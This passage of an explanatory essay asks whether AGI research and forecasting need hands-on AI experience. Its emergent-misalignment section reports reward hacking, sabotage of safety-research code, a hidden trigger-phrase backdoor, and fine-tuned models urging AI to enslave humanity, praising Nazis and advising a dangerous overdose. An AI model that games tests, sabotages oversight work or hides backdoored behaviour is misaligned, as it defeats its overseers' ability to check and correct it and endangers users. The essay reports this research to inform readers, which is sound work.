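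MIRI's researchers did solve some of the problems in their guide, at least in theory. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm called a logical inductor, which is far too slow to use but can assign probabilities to mathematical statements long before it can prove or refute them. Its probabilities improve enough over time that nobody with limited computing power could make unlimited money by betting against them while risking only a fixed sum. It also learns to trust its own future beliefs, which the agents in the Löbian problem could not do.

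In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, most of which it kept secret. It hired software engineers and looked for an alternative to ordinary machine learning whose inner workings people could understand. In December 2020 it announced that this work had made only limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. In January 2024 it judged that research on aligning AI was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it prioritized persuading governments and the public to halt the development of AI smarter than people. Later that year the team that worked on the mathematical foundations left.

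These announcements count against the hope that a small group of theorists could work out how to build a Friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one. They are weaker evidence about the value of practical experience. The work MIRI reported on in 2020 involved a lot of programming, so it was not a clean test of theory alone. MIRI also believes that researchers with years of machine learning experience are nowhere near a solution, and nobody has yet proved it wrong.

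MIRI probably had more influence by persuading people that there was a problem. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and supporter of the institute, called this by far its most important contribution. Yudkowsky did not need experience in narrow AI to persuade them.

### Insecure code and admiration for Nazis

Researchers can now run the kind of experiments that Karnofsky wanted. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, which normally behaves well, a little extra training on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security hole. The answers did not mention the hole, and nothing in the training data concerned ethics, politics or people.

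The team then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. On eight questions chosen for the main test, it gave what the team called misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humanity, praise for leading Nazis, and advice to a bored user to take a dangerous dose of pills. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. An open model from Alibaba, given the same training, did so about 5 per cent of the time.

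Several comparisons helped to narrow down the cause.

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| Secure code instead of insecure code | No misaligned answers on the main questions |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it to teach a security class | Almost no misaligned answers |
| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase appears in the request | Misaligned answers almost only when the phrase appears |

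The second comparison is the most informative. The code was identical, so the bad code itself did not cause the change. The model's practice in deceiving a user who trusted it seems to have mattered instead. The third comparison is a small example of Yudkowsky's worry about context change, because somebody who tested that model without knowing the trigger phrase would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

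Betley and his colleagues found the effect by accident while following up an earlier study of whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. Before publishing, they showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to people. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the result either. He thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that many kinds of good behaviour, including writing secure code, had become linked inside the model.

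The result bears on a question that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt argued about in 2013. Yudkowsky said that the difference between a good life and a bad one is not a natural category, so an AI would have no reason to learn it just to make accurate predictions. Steinhardt replied that an AI that predicts people would form a concept of what they really want, although it might not care about what they want. A model that praises Nazis after being trained on insecure code must have learned something that the two have in common. This favours Steinhardt's view, although a rough notion of villainy is far from a reliable understanding of human values.

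Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside its models that was associated with disreputable characters in the original training text and grew stronger when a model began behaving badly. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed most of the damage.

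In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the problem could arise from more realistic training. Its researchers told a model how to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on tests where cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model also tried to sabotage code for safety research in about 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

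It is hard to see how anyone could have derived these results from decision theory, because they depend on what a particular kind of network learns from human writing. Even so, the discovery did not require years of work on narrow AI. Betley's team used OpenAI's commercial service to train GPT-4o on a fairly small set of examples. They had to watch carefully for odd results and judge which comparisons to make. They also needed a powerful general model, which nobody had in 2010.

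### The case for theory today

People who still put theory first argue that experiments cannot provide the assurance that matters most. An AI with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* clean tests can rule out only failure rates above that level with 95 per cent confidence. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be three in a million, and a service that answers a billion questions a day could fail 3,000 times a day.

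This calculation also assumes that the questions people ask later resemble the tests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now lead MIRI's public campaign, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this assumption will fail for the most dangerous systems. In their view, researchers can practice only while the AI is too weak to defeat its makers, but their methods must work once it is strong enough to do so. They compare present-day AI to alchemy, in which people knew many recipes but did not understand why any of them worked. They do not claim that theory will be ready in time, and they want governments to stop the development of such systems.

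Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a test on a weak system may reveal little about a strong one. But a theory may not apply to real systems either, if it describes a kind that nobody builds. Engineers have also learned a great deal from failures too small to be catastrophic, such as emergent misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument deserves more weight if dangerous abilities arrive too suddenly for people to see such failures first.

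The Alignment Research Center tries to develop theory about the networks that companies actually use. It wants to explain mathematically how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, so that people could estimate the chance of a disastrous action without waiting for one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried this on small Transformers. They chose words that the network would produce for fewer than one input in 100,000 and let each estimation method run the network only about 65,000 times, so ordinary testing would usually never produce the word.

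One kind of method searched for inputs that made the word more likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced. The other fitted a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and extrapolated to the rare cases, which is closer to the centre's theoretical aims. Both did better than ordinary testing, and the search for inputs did best. Wu and Hilton had a mathematical reason to try each method, but they had to run them on trained networks to find out which was better.

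## Researchers who came from outside the field

One clear success by someone with no background in AI would show that AGI research does not strictly require that background. Jared Kaplan, who moved into AI from physics, comes close to being such a case, but several of his co-authors had years of experience with language models. John Carmack is a useful second case because he came to AGI from programming rather than physics and has publicly described his early mistakes.

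### Carmack's reading and his first mistakes

Carmack founded id Software and wrote the games Wolfenstein 3D, Doom and Quake. He then spent a decade on rockets and later worked on virtual reality at Oculus, which became part of Meta. While he was there, OpenAI's founders tried to recruit him. Carmack (2025) recalls in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* that he was flattered, because "I wasn't an AI guy". After reading about AI, he decided that it was the most important thing he could work on, and he founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to pursue AGI.

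John Carmack's reading included Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning, which he read twice. Sutton later joined Carmack's company, Keen Technologies. By 2025 Keen had six researchers, some from universities and some from industry.

Carmack lists several missteps. He was used to programming close to the hardware, so he began by writing his own code for graphics processors. He then moved up through two layers of ready-made software before settling on PyTorch, a standard toolkit that makes it much quicker to try out ideas. He also spent too long running small experiments on his own machines. He chose games for the Sega Master System, partly to be contrarian, but gave them up so he could compare his results with the large body of research on Atari games.

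His most ambitious early idea was to let a program learn from television. It would explore an endless supply of videos and games, following its own curiosity. He thought a program that had already learned that objects continue to exist when out of sight would pick up games faster. He put the idea aside when he found that just playing several games posed plenty of fundamental problems.

In an afternoon, an experienced colleague could have warned him about the software, the small experiments and the Sega games. These mistakes delayed him but did not stop him, which suggests that experience is helpful rather than strictly necessary. But experts could not have told him whether the television idea would work.

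### Why he chose Atari

Carmack deliberately stayed away from language models. He finds their achievements awe-inspiring, but he believes in learning from a continuous stream of experience, as people and animals do. He says a language model can "know everything without learning anything".

Carmack did have one worry about this choice. He thought that if a language model could learn an environment unlike anything in its training data when asked to, even very inefficiently, that would be an important new case of Sutton's bitter lesson. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this has largely happened for short puzzles. But Carmack wants a program that goes on learning for years. The ARC-AGI-3 games also wait for the player to move, and the model keeps what it has learned in its notes and working memory, without changing the network itself.

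He likes Atari games because no researcher designed them. He says people who build an environment to test their own idea will inevitably make it easier for the idea to look good. The games also differ enough for researchers to ask useful questions, such as why a technique helps in one game and not in another. He decided against Minecraft and Pokémon because a more complicated game would not help with problems that are still unsolved in simple ones. It would also tempt researchers to let the program read the game's internal data instead of the screen.

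High scores don't show how slowly the programs learn. Carmack compares their usual month or more of non-stop practice with the hour or so a graduate student needs to pick up a game. Some newer programs need far less practice, but he thinks their results come with caveats, since scores vary a lot from run to run.

### A robot at the joystick

In most Atari research, the game stops while the program chooses an action, then carries it out immediately. Carmack objects that "reality is not a turn based game". His team changed the software so that the game keeps running while the program chooses. They then built a robot to play on a real console. A camera captures the screen, motors move the joystick, and a laptop runs the learning program. They tested it on eight games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert.

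The first obstacle was speed, because the games run at 60 frames a second. On ordinary hardware, a good version of an older learning program can make about 15 decisions a second, so it acts on every fourth frame. Some newer programs, which learn from much less play, are orders of magnitude too slow to keep up.

Delay caused more trouble. People take more than 160 milliseconds on average to respond in a simple reaction test, which is about ten frames of an Atari game. Many older algorithms cope fairly well with such a delay, and their scores fall gradually, but many of the best recent ones fail. They learn to predict what each action will lead to as if its effect were immediate. When there is a delay, the program attributes the result of an earlier action to the latest one. A programmer can fix much of this by giving the program a list of the actions that have not yet taken effect. Carmack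 considers that a way of avoiding the problem, since the programmer has to build the right delay into the system.

The program needs the game score as its reward, and the hardest part of the project was reading that score reliably from the camera picture. The team had read Minsky's remark that easy things are hard, but the difficulty was still unexpected because recognising digits is a beginner's exercise in machine learning. They wrote several score readers and still worried that these would fail in front of an audience. They also had to drop some games that hide the score or move it around.

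Carmack's largest complaint is that programs forget. If a program masters one game and then spends millions of steps on others, it plays almost at random when it returns to the first. It relearns the game faster than it learned it the first time, but people can keep much of a skill for years without practice.

The cause is how neural networks store what they learn. Every adjustment changes the network's output for every situation, at least slightly. Even if the adjustments for a new game are random noise for the old one, they do not cancel out. After *n* independent random steps, a quantity has typically drifted √*n* times as far as it would in one step, so a billion steps produce about 32,000 times the drift of a single step.

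Developers of language models avoid most of this forgetting by mixing their data. Each adjustment to the model draws on a huge random sample of text, so no subject is absent for long. Carmack argues that a model trained on one book after another would forget each book as it learned the next. A robot has to learn from its experiences in order unless it stores them and replays them later. Sutton would like a program to learn from experience as it arrives, without storing it, but Carmack doubts that such a program could learn varied tasks over many days.

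Programs also gain surprisingly little from earlier games. Carmack says that even the best programs, after weeks spent mastering dozens of games, start a new one playing "like an idiot". He cites DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on many tasks, for which training on other games made a new one harder to learn. He proposes a test in which a program cycles through a set of games and only its scores in the last cycle count. To do well, it would have to learn quickly, remember what it learned, and apply it to other games.

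### Whether Carmack is a counterexample

Carmack had no background in AI when he started, but he soon began to acquire one by working on Atari games, which are very narrow tasks. Much of what he reported in 2025 came from building things, including two results that nobody would work out from a textbook. The first involved the filters a network uses to examine small patches of a picture. A five-by-five-pixel filter can do everything a three-by-three one can, because the network can set the outer values to zero, yet in his experiments the larger filter often learned worse. The second came from replacing his simple image network with a much larger one that was among the best at classifying photographs. He tried this twice, and the program played worse both times.

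Other items on Carmack's list depended less on building the robot. Researchers have written about forgetting in neural networks since the 1980s. Anyone can test the effect of delay without the robot by adding a couple of lines to existing software, as Carmack encourages people to do. The robot mainly revealed problems with motors, cameras and score readers.

His earlier career may have helped him more than his lack of AI training. Game programmers work to make computers respond within a fraction of a second, so they are unlikely to accept a simulation that waits for the player to act. *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), from Amii, the institute that published the talk, describes him as arguing that AI research has become too comfortable with turn-based simulations. He used experience from a neighbouring field to question an assumption that many specialists had stopped noticing.

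Carmack's path does not refute the strict claim, because the talk is mostly about unsolved problems and reports no advance towards AGI that other researchers have built on. It is better evidence against the weaker claim that people should finish training in narrow AI before they start on AGI. Carmack did both at once, and he chose his narrow tasks for what they might reveal about general learning. Few newcomers, though, have his skill as a programmer or can persuade the author of the textbook to join them.

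### The average newcomer and the winning newcomer

Research on other sciences covers many more people than a handful of careers in AI. Two large studies seem to contradict each other.

In 2025 Ryan Hill and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of researchers who change direction, covering 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) reports that the new work has less impact, and that this "pivot penalty" grows with the distance of the move. The study measured distance by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its author cited in earlier work, with no overlap counting as the greatest distance. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the penalty appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and has become more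 noticeable over time.

*Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) found an advantage for outsiders on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. The study covered 166 problems posted by 26 companies, whose own laboratories had tried and failed to solve most of them. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions, 59 won prizes, and the companies counted 49 of the problems as solved.

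Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the entrants how far each problem lay from their expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). They had complete answers from 320 people, including 39 winners. By their estimate, each step away from the entrant's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent. In one case, a company had consulted specialists inside and outside the firm about a puzzling result in toxicology. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field.

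The evidence for this advantage is not very strong. The estimate barely reached statistical significance, and it lost significance when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded the 36 entries from people who reported working in teams. About 65 per cent of the entrants had doctorates, and most winners based their solutions at least partly on earlier work by themselves or others, so the outsiders were not amateurs. The average distance was 2.9, where 4 meant the boundary of the entrant's expertise, so the typical entrant was still working within their own field.

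Self-selection also affects the result. People entered only if they thought they had something to offer, so those whose expertise was too far from a problem probably stayed away. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that if everyone had to try, the benefit would rise with distance and then fall. Self-selection may also explain why about 22 per cent of the women in the survey had won, compared with 11 per cent of the men. Women were less likely to submit a solution, perhaps because they entered only when they were confident of their answer.

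The companies also posted only problems that insiders had not solved, which excluded most of the cases where ordinary expertise is enough, and they may have preferred solutions that looked different from their own failed attempts.

Both findings can be true, because one concerns the typical result of moving to a new field and the other concerns who wins when many people try. Suppose each outsider has only a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 outsiders succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Ten insiders might each have a much better chance, but if they all rely on the same method and it doesn't work, they all fail. A company that has already watched its insiders fail should therefore invite outsiders, even though nearly all of them will fail too.

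The pivot penalty is also hard to interpret. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, and those researchers may overlook good work by someone they do not know, so part of the penalty may reflect missing credentials. Researchers also choose when to move, and some may do so because their old line of work has stopped producing results. But the penalty appears at every career stage and level of productivity, so it cannot simply be the result of weak or inexperienced people moving more often.

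For AGI, the pivot study is probably the better guide to what an individual newcomer should expect, but the contest study still gives the field a reason to welcome newcomers. The contest result is harder to apply directly because InnoCentive's staff helped companies turn each problem into a short statement with clear criteria for success, and AGI has no such statement. A newcomer is most likely to do well on a part of the problem that somebody has already defined, such as a benchmark or a mathematical conjecture.

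### When AI agents do the engineering

Carmack began by writing code for graphics processors because that was what he knew. A newcomer in 2026 can ask an AI agent to write the code, rent the processors and run the experiments. If outsiders mainly lacked engineering skills, their disadvantage should now be much smaller.

AI companies report impressive results from using their own agents in research. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. In June Anthropic cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended programming sessions as evidence in a post on AI that builds itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical report does not mention Sol's contribution to the smaller model's training, and that a language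 model graded Anthropic's sessions.

Agents have done well in more controlled comparisons when a computer can score every attempt. For example, they have beaten humans at speeding up the training of a small language model. In another project, a group of agents studied how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and did better than people working under set limits. But agents can also use a score to see when they have improved, while researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

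Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, rented processors, full web access and $3,000 for calls to the model. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

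| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled almost all the engineering. They repaired faulty processor set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. This surprised the team's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

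The research went wrong early. Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents then tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor. In the project on tables of data, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

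Reviews by other AI systems found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But these reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

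Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This model found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced an underpowered study that contributed nothing new.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, though they disclosed this and released the reviews so that others could check them. The agents had six days, far less than the months the original authors spent, although they did not use all the resources available to them. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since, and higher reasoning effort had already improved the work in this experiment, so these results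 from mid-2026 agents may not hold for long.

The agents' results still help to separate the kinds of expertise. Engineering skill is becoming easier to obtain, which should help outsiders. The agents lacked something closer to experience with research methods. They were poor at judging whether a test was strong enough to rule out an idea, which criticism mattered most, and when to abandon a plan. Carmack shows this kind of judgement in preferring games that no researcher designed, which protects him from the easy, artificial tests the agents relied on.

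The agents' failure is also evidence about whether builders can pass on what they know in writing. Language models have trained on far more research papers than any person could read. That seems to have been enough for the agents to propose sensible first ideas, but not to respond well when those ideas failed. Papers rarely describe the weeks in which a researcher decides that an experiment was too weak and designs a better one. The failure fits the claim that some research skill comes only from practice, though the agents may have failed for other reasons, such as losing track of instructions during a long project.

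Researchers may be able to develop research judgement outside narrow AI. Physicists and biologists also learn to distrust a small experiment, and Kaplan's work on scaling suggests that such habits carry over. To test this directly, one could give the same open question and the same AI agents to two groups of experienced scientists, only one of which had worked in machine learning. If both groups did equally well, the scarce skill would be general research judgement, which a newcomer from another science might already have.

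## Whether experience improves forecasts of AGI

Experienced researchers regularly judge which problems are nearly solved and which will take years, so they would plausibly be better than other people at judging how far away AGI is. This claim is weaker than the experience argument, since someone could be good at building AI but bad at forecasting it. It is also easier to test, because researchers have published forecasts since the 1950s.

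### An error in a spreadsheet

The best-known test is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, and 95 of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they classed as expert with the other 33. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. About 34 per cent of the expert predictions and 39 per cent of the others put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts predicted no better than the others.

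Four years later Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, found that this comparison was mistaken. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label covered both experts who relied on intuition and amateurs who relied on experts. Experts who gave an argument or a model were counted as non-experts. Moravec, Brooks and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted an edited version of the data by occupation.

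| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers' forecasts resemble those of futurists more than those of other AI researchers, although the data are very sparse. This is probably because few people devote a career to something they expect to take two centuries. The difference does not show which group's forecasts are more accurate.

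The 2012 paper also has an argument from psychology, which the error does not affect. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but forecasters of AGI get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which is a large amount of ordinary work, from insight. Managers can estimate how long grind will take, and even video games rarely miss their release dates by a huge margin. Mathematicians, however, seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. If AGI needs only grind, people who have done similar work should be able to estimate how long it will take, but if it needs an unknown insight, their experience helps them little.

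### Hanson's question about subfields

Hanson tried to get around the lack of feedback by asking researchers about past progress. From 2012 to 2017 he asked people with about twenty years in a subfield of AI how far the subfield had come in that time, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. He wanted them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they would not pick only the areas that had gone well.

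In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson put his own area, probabilistic reasoning, at 5 to 10 per cent. Mitchell said 5 per cent for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie 20 per cent for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1 per cent for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that in constraint satisfaction, which includes timetabling, machines had passed human ability before the twenty years began.

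If a field covers 5 per cent of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years at the same pace, or 200 years if it covers 10 per cent. Hanson inferred that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) counts about 15 people in his sample and calculates a median of 372 years from 2020.

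The sample was small and consisted mostly of people Hanson happened to meet at conferences. The inference has also turned out poorly for language. Cardie's answer implied another 80 years from 2013, but within ten years language models had taken over many of her field's tasks. Dollar's pessimistic answer looks better, since robot hands are still poor. Cardie may have been right about how far her field had come. The mistake was to assume that the pace would stay the same, and she could not predict from her experience with the older methods what much larger neural networks would do.

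AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016 and used 107 of the answers. The results varied greatly with how long respondents had worked in their area.

| Time in the area | Number of answers | Implied median time to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |

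The veterans may have had better judgement or just been more discouraged, but arithmetic alone could produce much of this gap. Suppose a field covers 1 per cent of the distance in one decade and 9 per cent in the next. Someone who was there for both decades reports 10 per cent in 20 years, which implies 180 more years at that rate. Someone who arrived after the first decade reports 9 of the remaining 99 per cent in 10 years, which implies 100 more. They agree about what happened, but the veteran's forecast is longer because it averages in the slower decade. Two thirds of the respondents said that progress was accelerating, as it does in this example.

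### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Researchers' direct estimates of the time to human-level AI have usually been much shorter than Hanson's calculation. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) noted that people expected it in 30 or 40 years, although specialists said their own subfields had covered a tenth of the distance or less in twenty. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have overrepresented slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

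Surveys go back to 1972, when Donald Michie's respondents gave a median of about 50 years until human-level AI, or around 2022. Most people would not call ChatGPT, which came out that year, human-level AI, but the date no longer looks unreasonable. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machines.

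*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) began the longest series of comparable surveys. In 2016, researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. They also expected AI to beat people at translation by 2024 and at writing school essays by 2026, which were much better guesses. Later surveys gave an earlier date for machines outperforming people at every task. Respondents also answered a second question, about when every occupation could be fully automated.

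| Year of the answers | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 and 2023 dates for occupations come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The latest round of the survey was published in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the advances that changed Aaronson's mind. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, about 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

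The two columns are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so the second date should not be 56 years later. The survey paper offers no full explanation for the gap. The gap suggests that many researchers have no settled estimate and produce one when asked, much as Aaronson did when he chose thousands of years.

Experts also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews that October. About 22 per cent said AGI already existed, and 52 per cent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but this disagreement makes it unlikely that experts will agree on when AGI will arrive.

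### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

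The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. *If* that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The condition makes the dates sound earlier than they are. An 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all make only a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Experts put the upper quartile of their conditional forecast at 2065, so even odds without the condition would fall somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because it combines medians from different people.)

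Nobody can score these dates yet, but some forecasts about benchmarks can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, compared forecasts with what happened. His table would include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which consists of competitive programming problems. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80 per cent of the time.

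| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

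Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks readers would have done well to interpret the company heads' "six months" as six to eighteen months. AI experts still made large mistakes. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, though Todd cautions that formal validation could take years.

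So knowing the field seems to have helped a little, but these questions are not independent tests. Progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected it to stay fast, for whatever reason, did well on nearly all of them. Brooks's tally of forecasts about self-driving cars covers a period when progress was slower than optimists expected, and the executives were almost all wrong. Company leaders also see unreleased models and have a financial interest in high expectations, so their record does not isolate the effect of hands-on experience.

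The experts' lead may not have lasted. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected longer time horizons than the experts did. Over nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as the experts had. Superforecasters are good at revising their opinions, which may make up for starting with less knowledge of the field.

### What builders see and what they miss

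Someone who trains models sees them fail every day, and knows how much of a demonstration depends on careful preparation. This experience protects against reading too much into a demonstration, as Karpathy did after his perfect drive around Palo Alto. It can also lead a researcher to underestimate a newer method, because failures are vivid and the researcher may not notice that the method has made them irrelevant. Potts's experience gave him good reasons to expect GPT-3 to fail his logic questions.

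Specialists also tend to look at one area. In the 2016 survey, answers from people who named a narrow subfield implied a median of 44 years to reach human level, compared with 32 for those who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole. This is odd, since machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do. Specialists may give longer estimates because they know the obstacles in their own work in detail but know other people's successes only superficially.

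When people who build AI systems predict that a larger model or a different dataset will lower the error rate, they find out within days or weeks whether they were right. This feedback should make them better at judging what current methods will do in the next year or two, which fits the modest advantage Todd found. It helps much less with predicting events decades away or advances that depend on a method nobody has tried.

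### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the value of credentials

If experience improves forecasts only modestly, it is unclear how much a person's technical standing should count in arguments about AGI. People have argued about this with regard to Yudkowsky, who has no degree and no career in machine learning. In 2017 Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself far more capable, is impossible. Yudkowsky wrote a long reply. A critic later complained that Yudkowsky dismissed people who disagreed with him as having no coherent technical view, although Chollet's opinions came from real expertise in the technology. Yudkowsky answered that he had already refuted Chollet on the main technical point and did not consider him his leading opponent.

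That point concerned the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet took this to count against general intelligence. But most possible problems have no pattern, so past data would not help a learner predict the future. The real world has many regularities that a learner can exploit. Armstrong and Sotala had made the same reply to another author in 2012, noting that the theorems do not rule out a machine that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

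Yudkowsky was right about this, and readers can check it without having trained a network. Chollet's years with Keras give him no special authority over what a theorem implies. His experience counts for more when he judges how poorly present systems generalise, because that depends on having watched many of them. Aaronson thought Chollet was far too certain, and Yudkowsky's critic reasonably argued that the same was true of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's arguments do not support his near-certainty of disaster, because refuting a bad argument against an intelligence explosion does not show that one will happen.

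Defenders of careful outsiders add that credentials cannot settle a dispute when both sides have them, as do LeCun and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and disagrees with LeCun about the danger. A student can also finish a doctorate in machine learning without studying AGI. Opponents reply that if present-day AI is so different from AGI that experts have no relevant knowledge, then Yudkowsky has none either. Most readers also lack the time to check every argument, so they have to rely on qualifications, as they do with doctors. The comparison is imperfect because doctors find out whether their patients recover, while forecasters of AGI have had no equivalent feedback.

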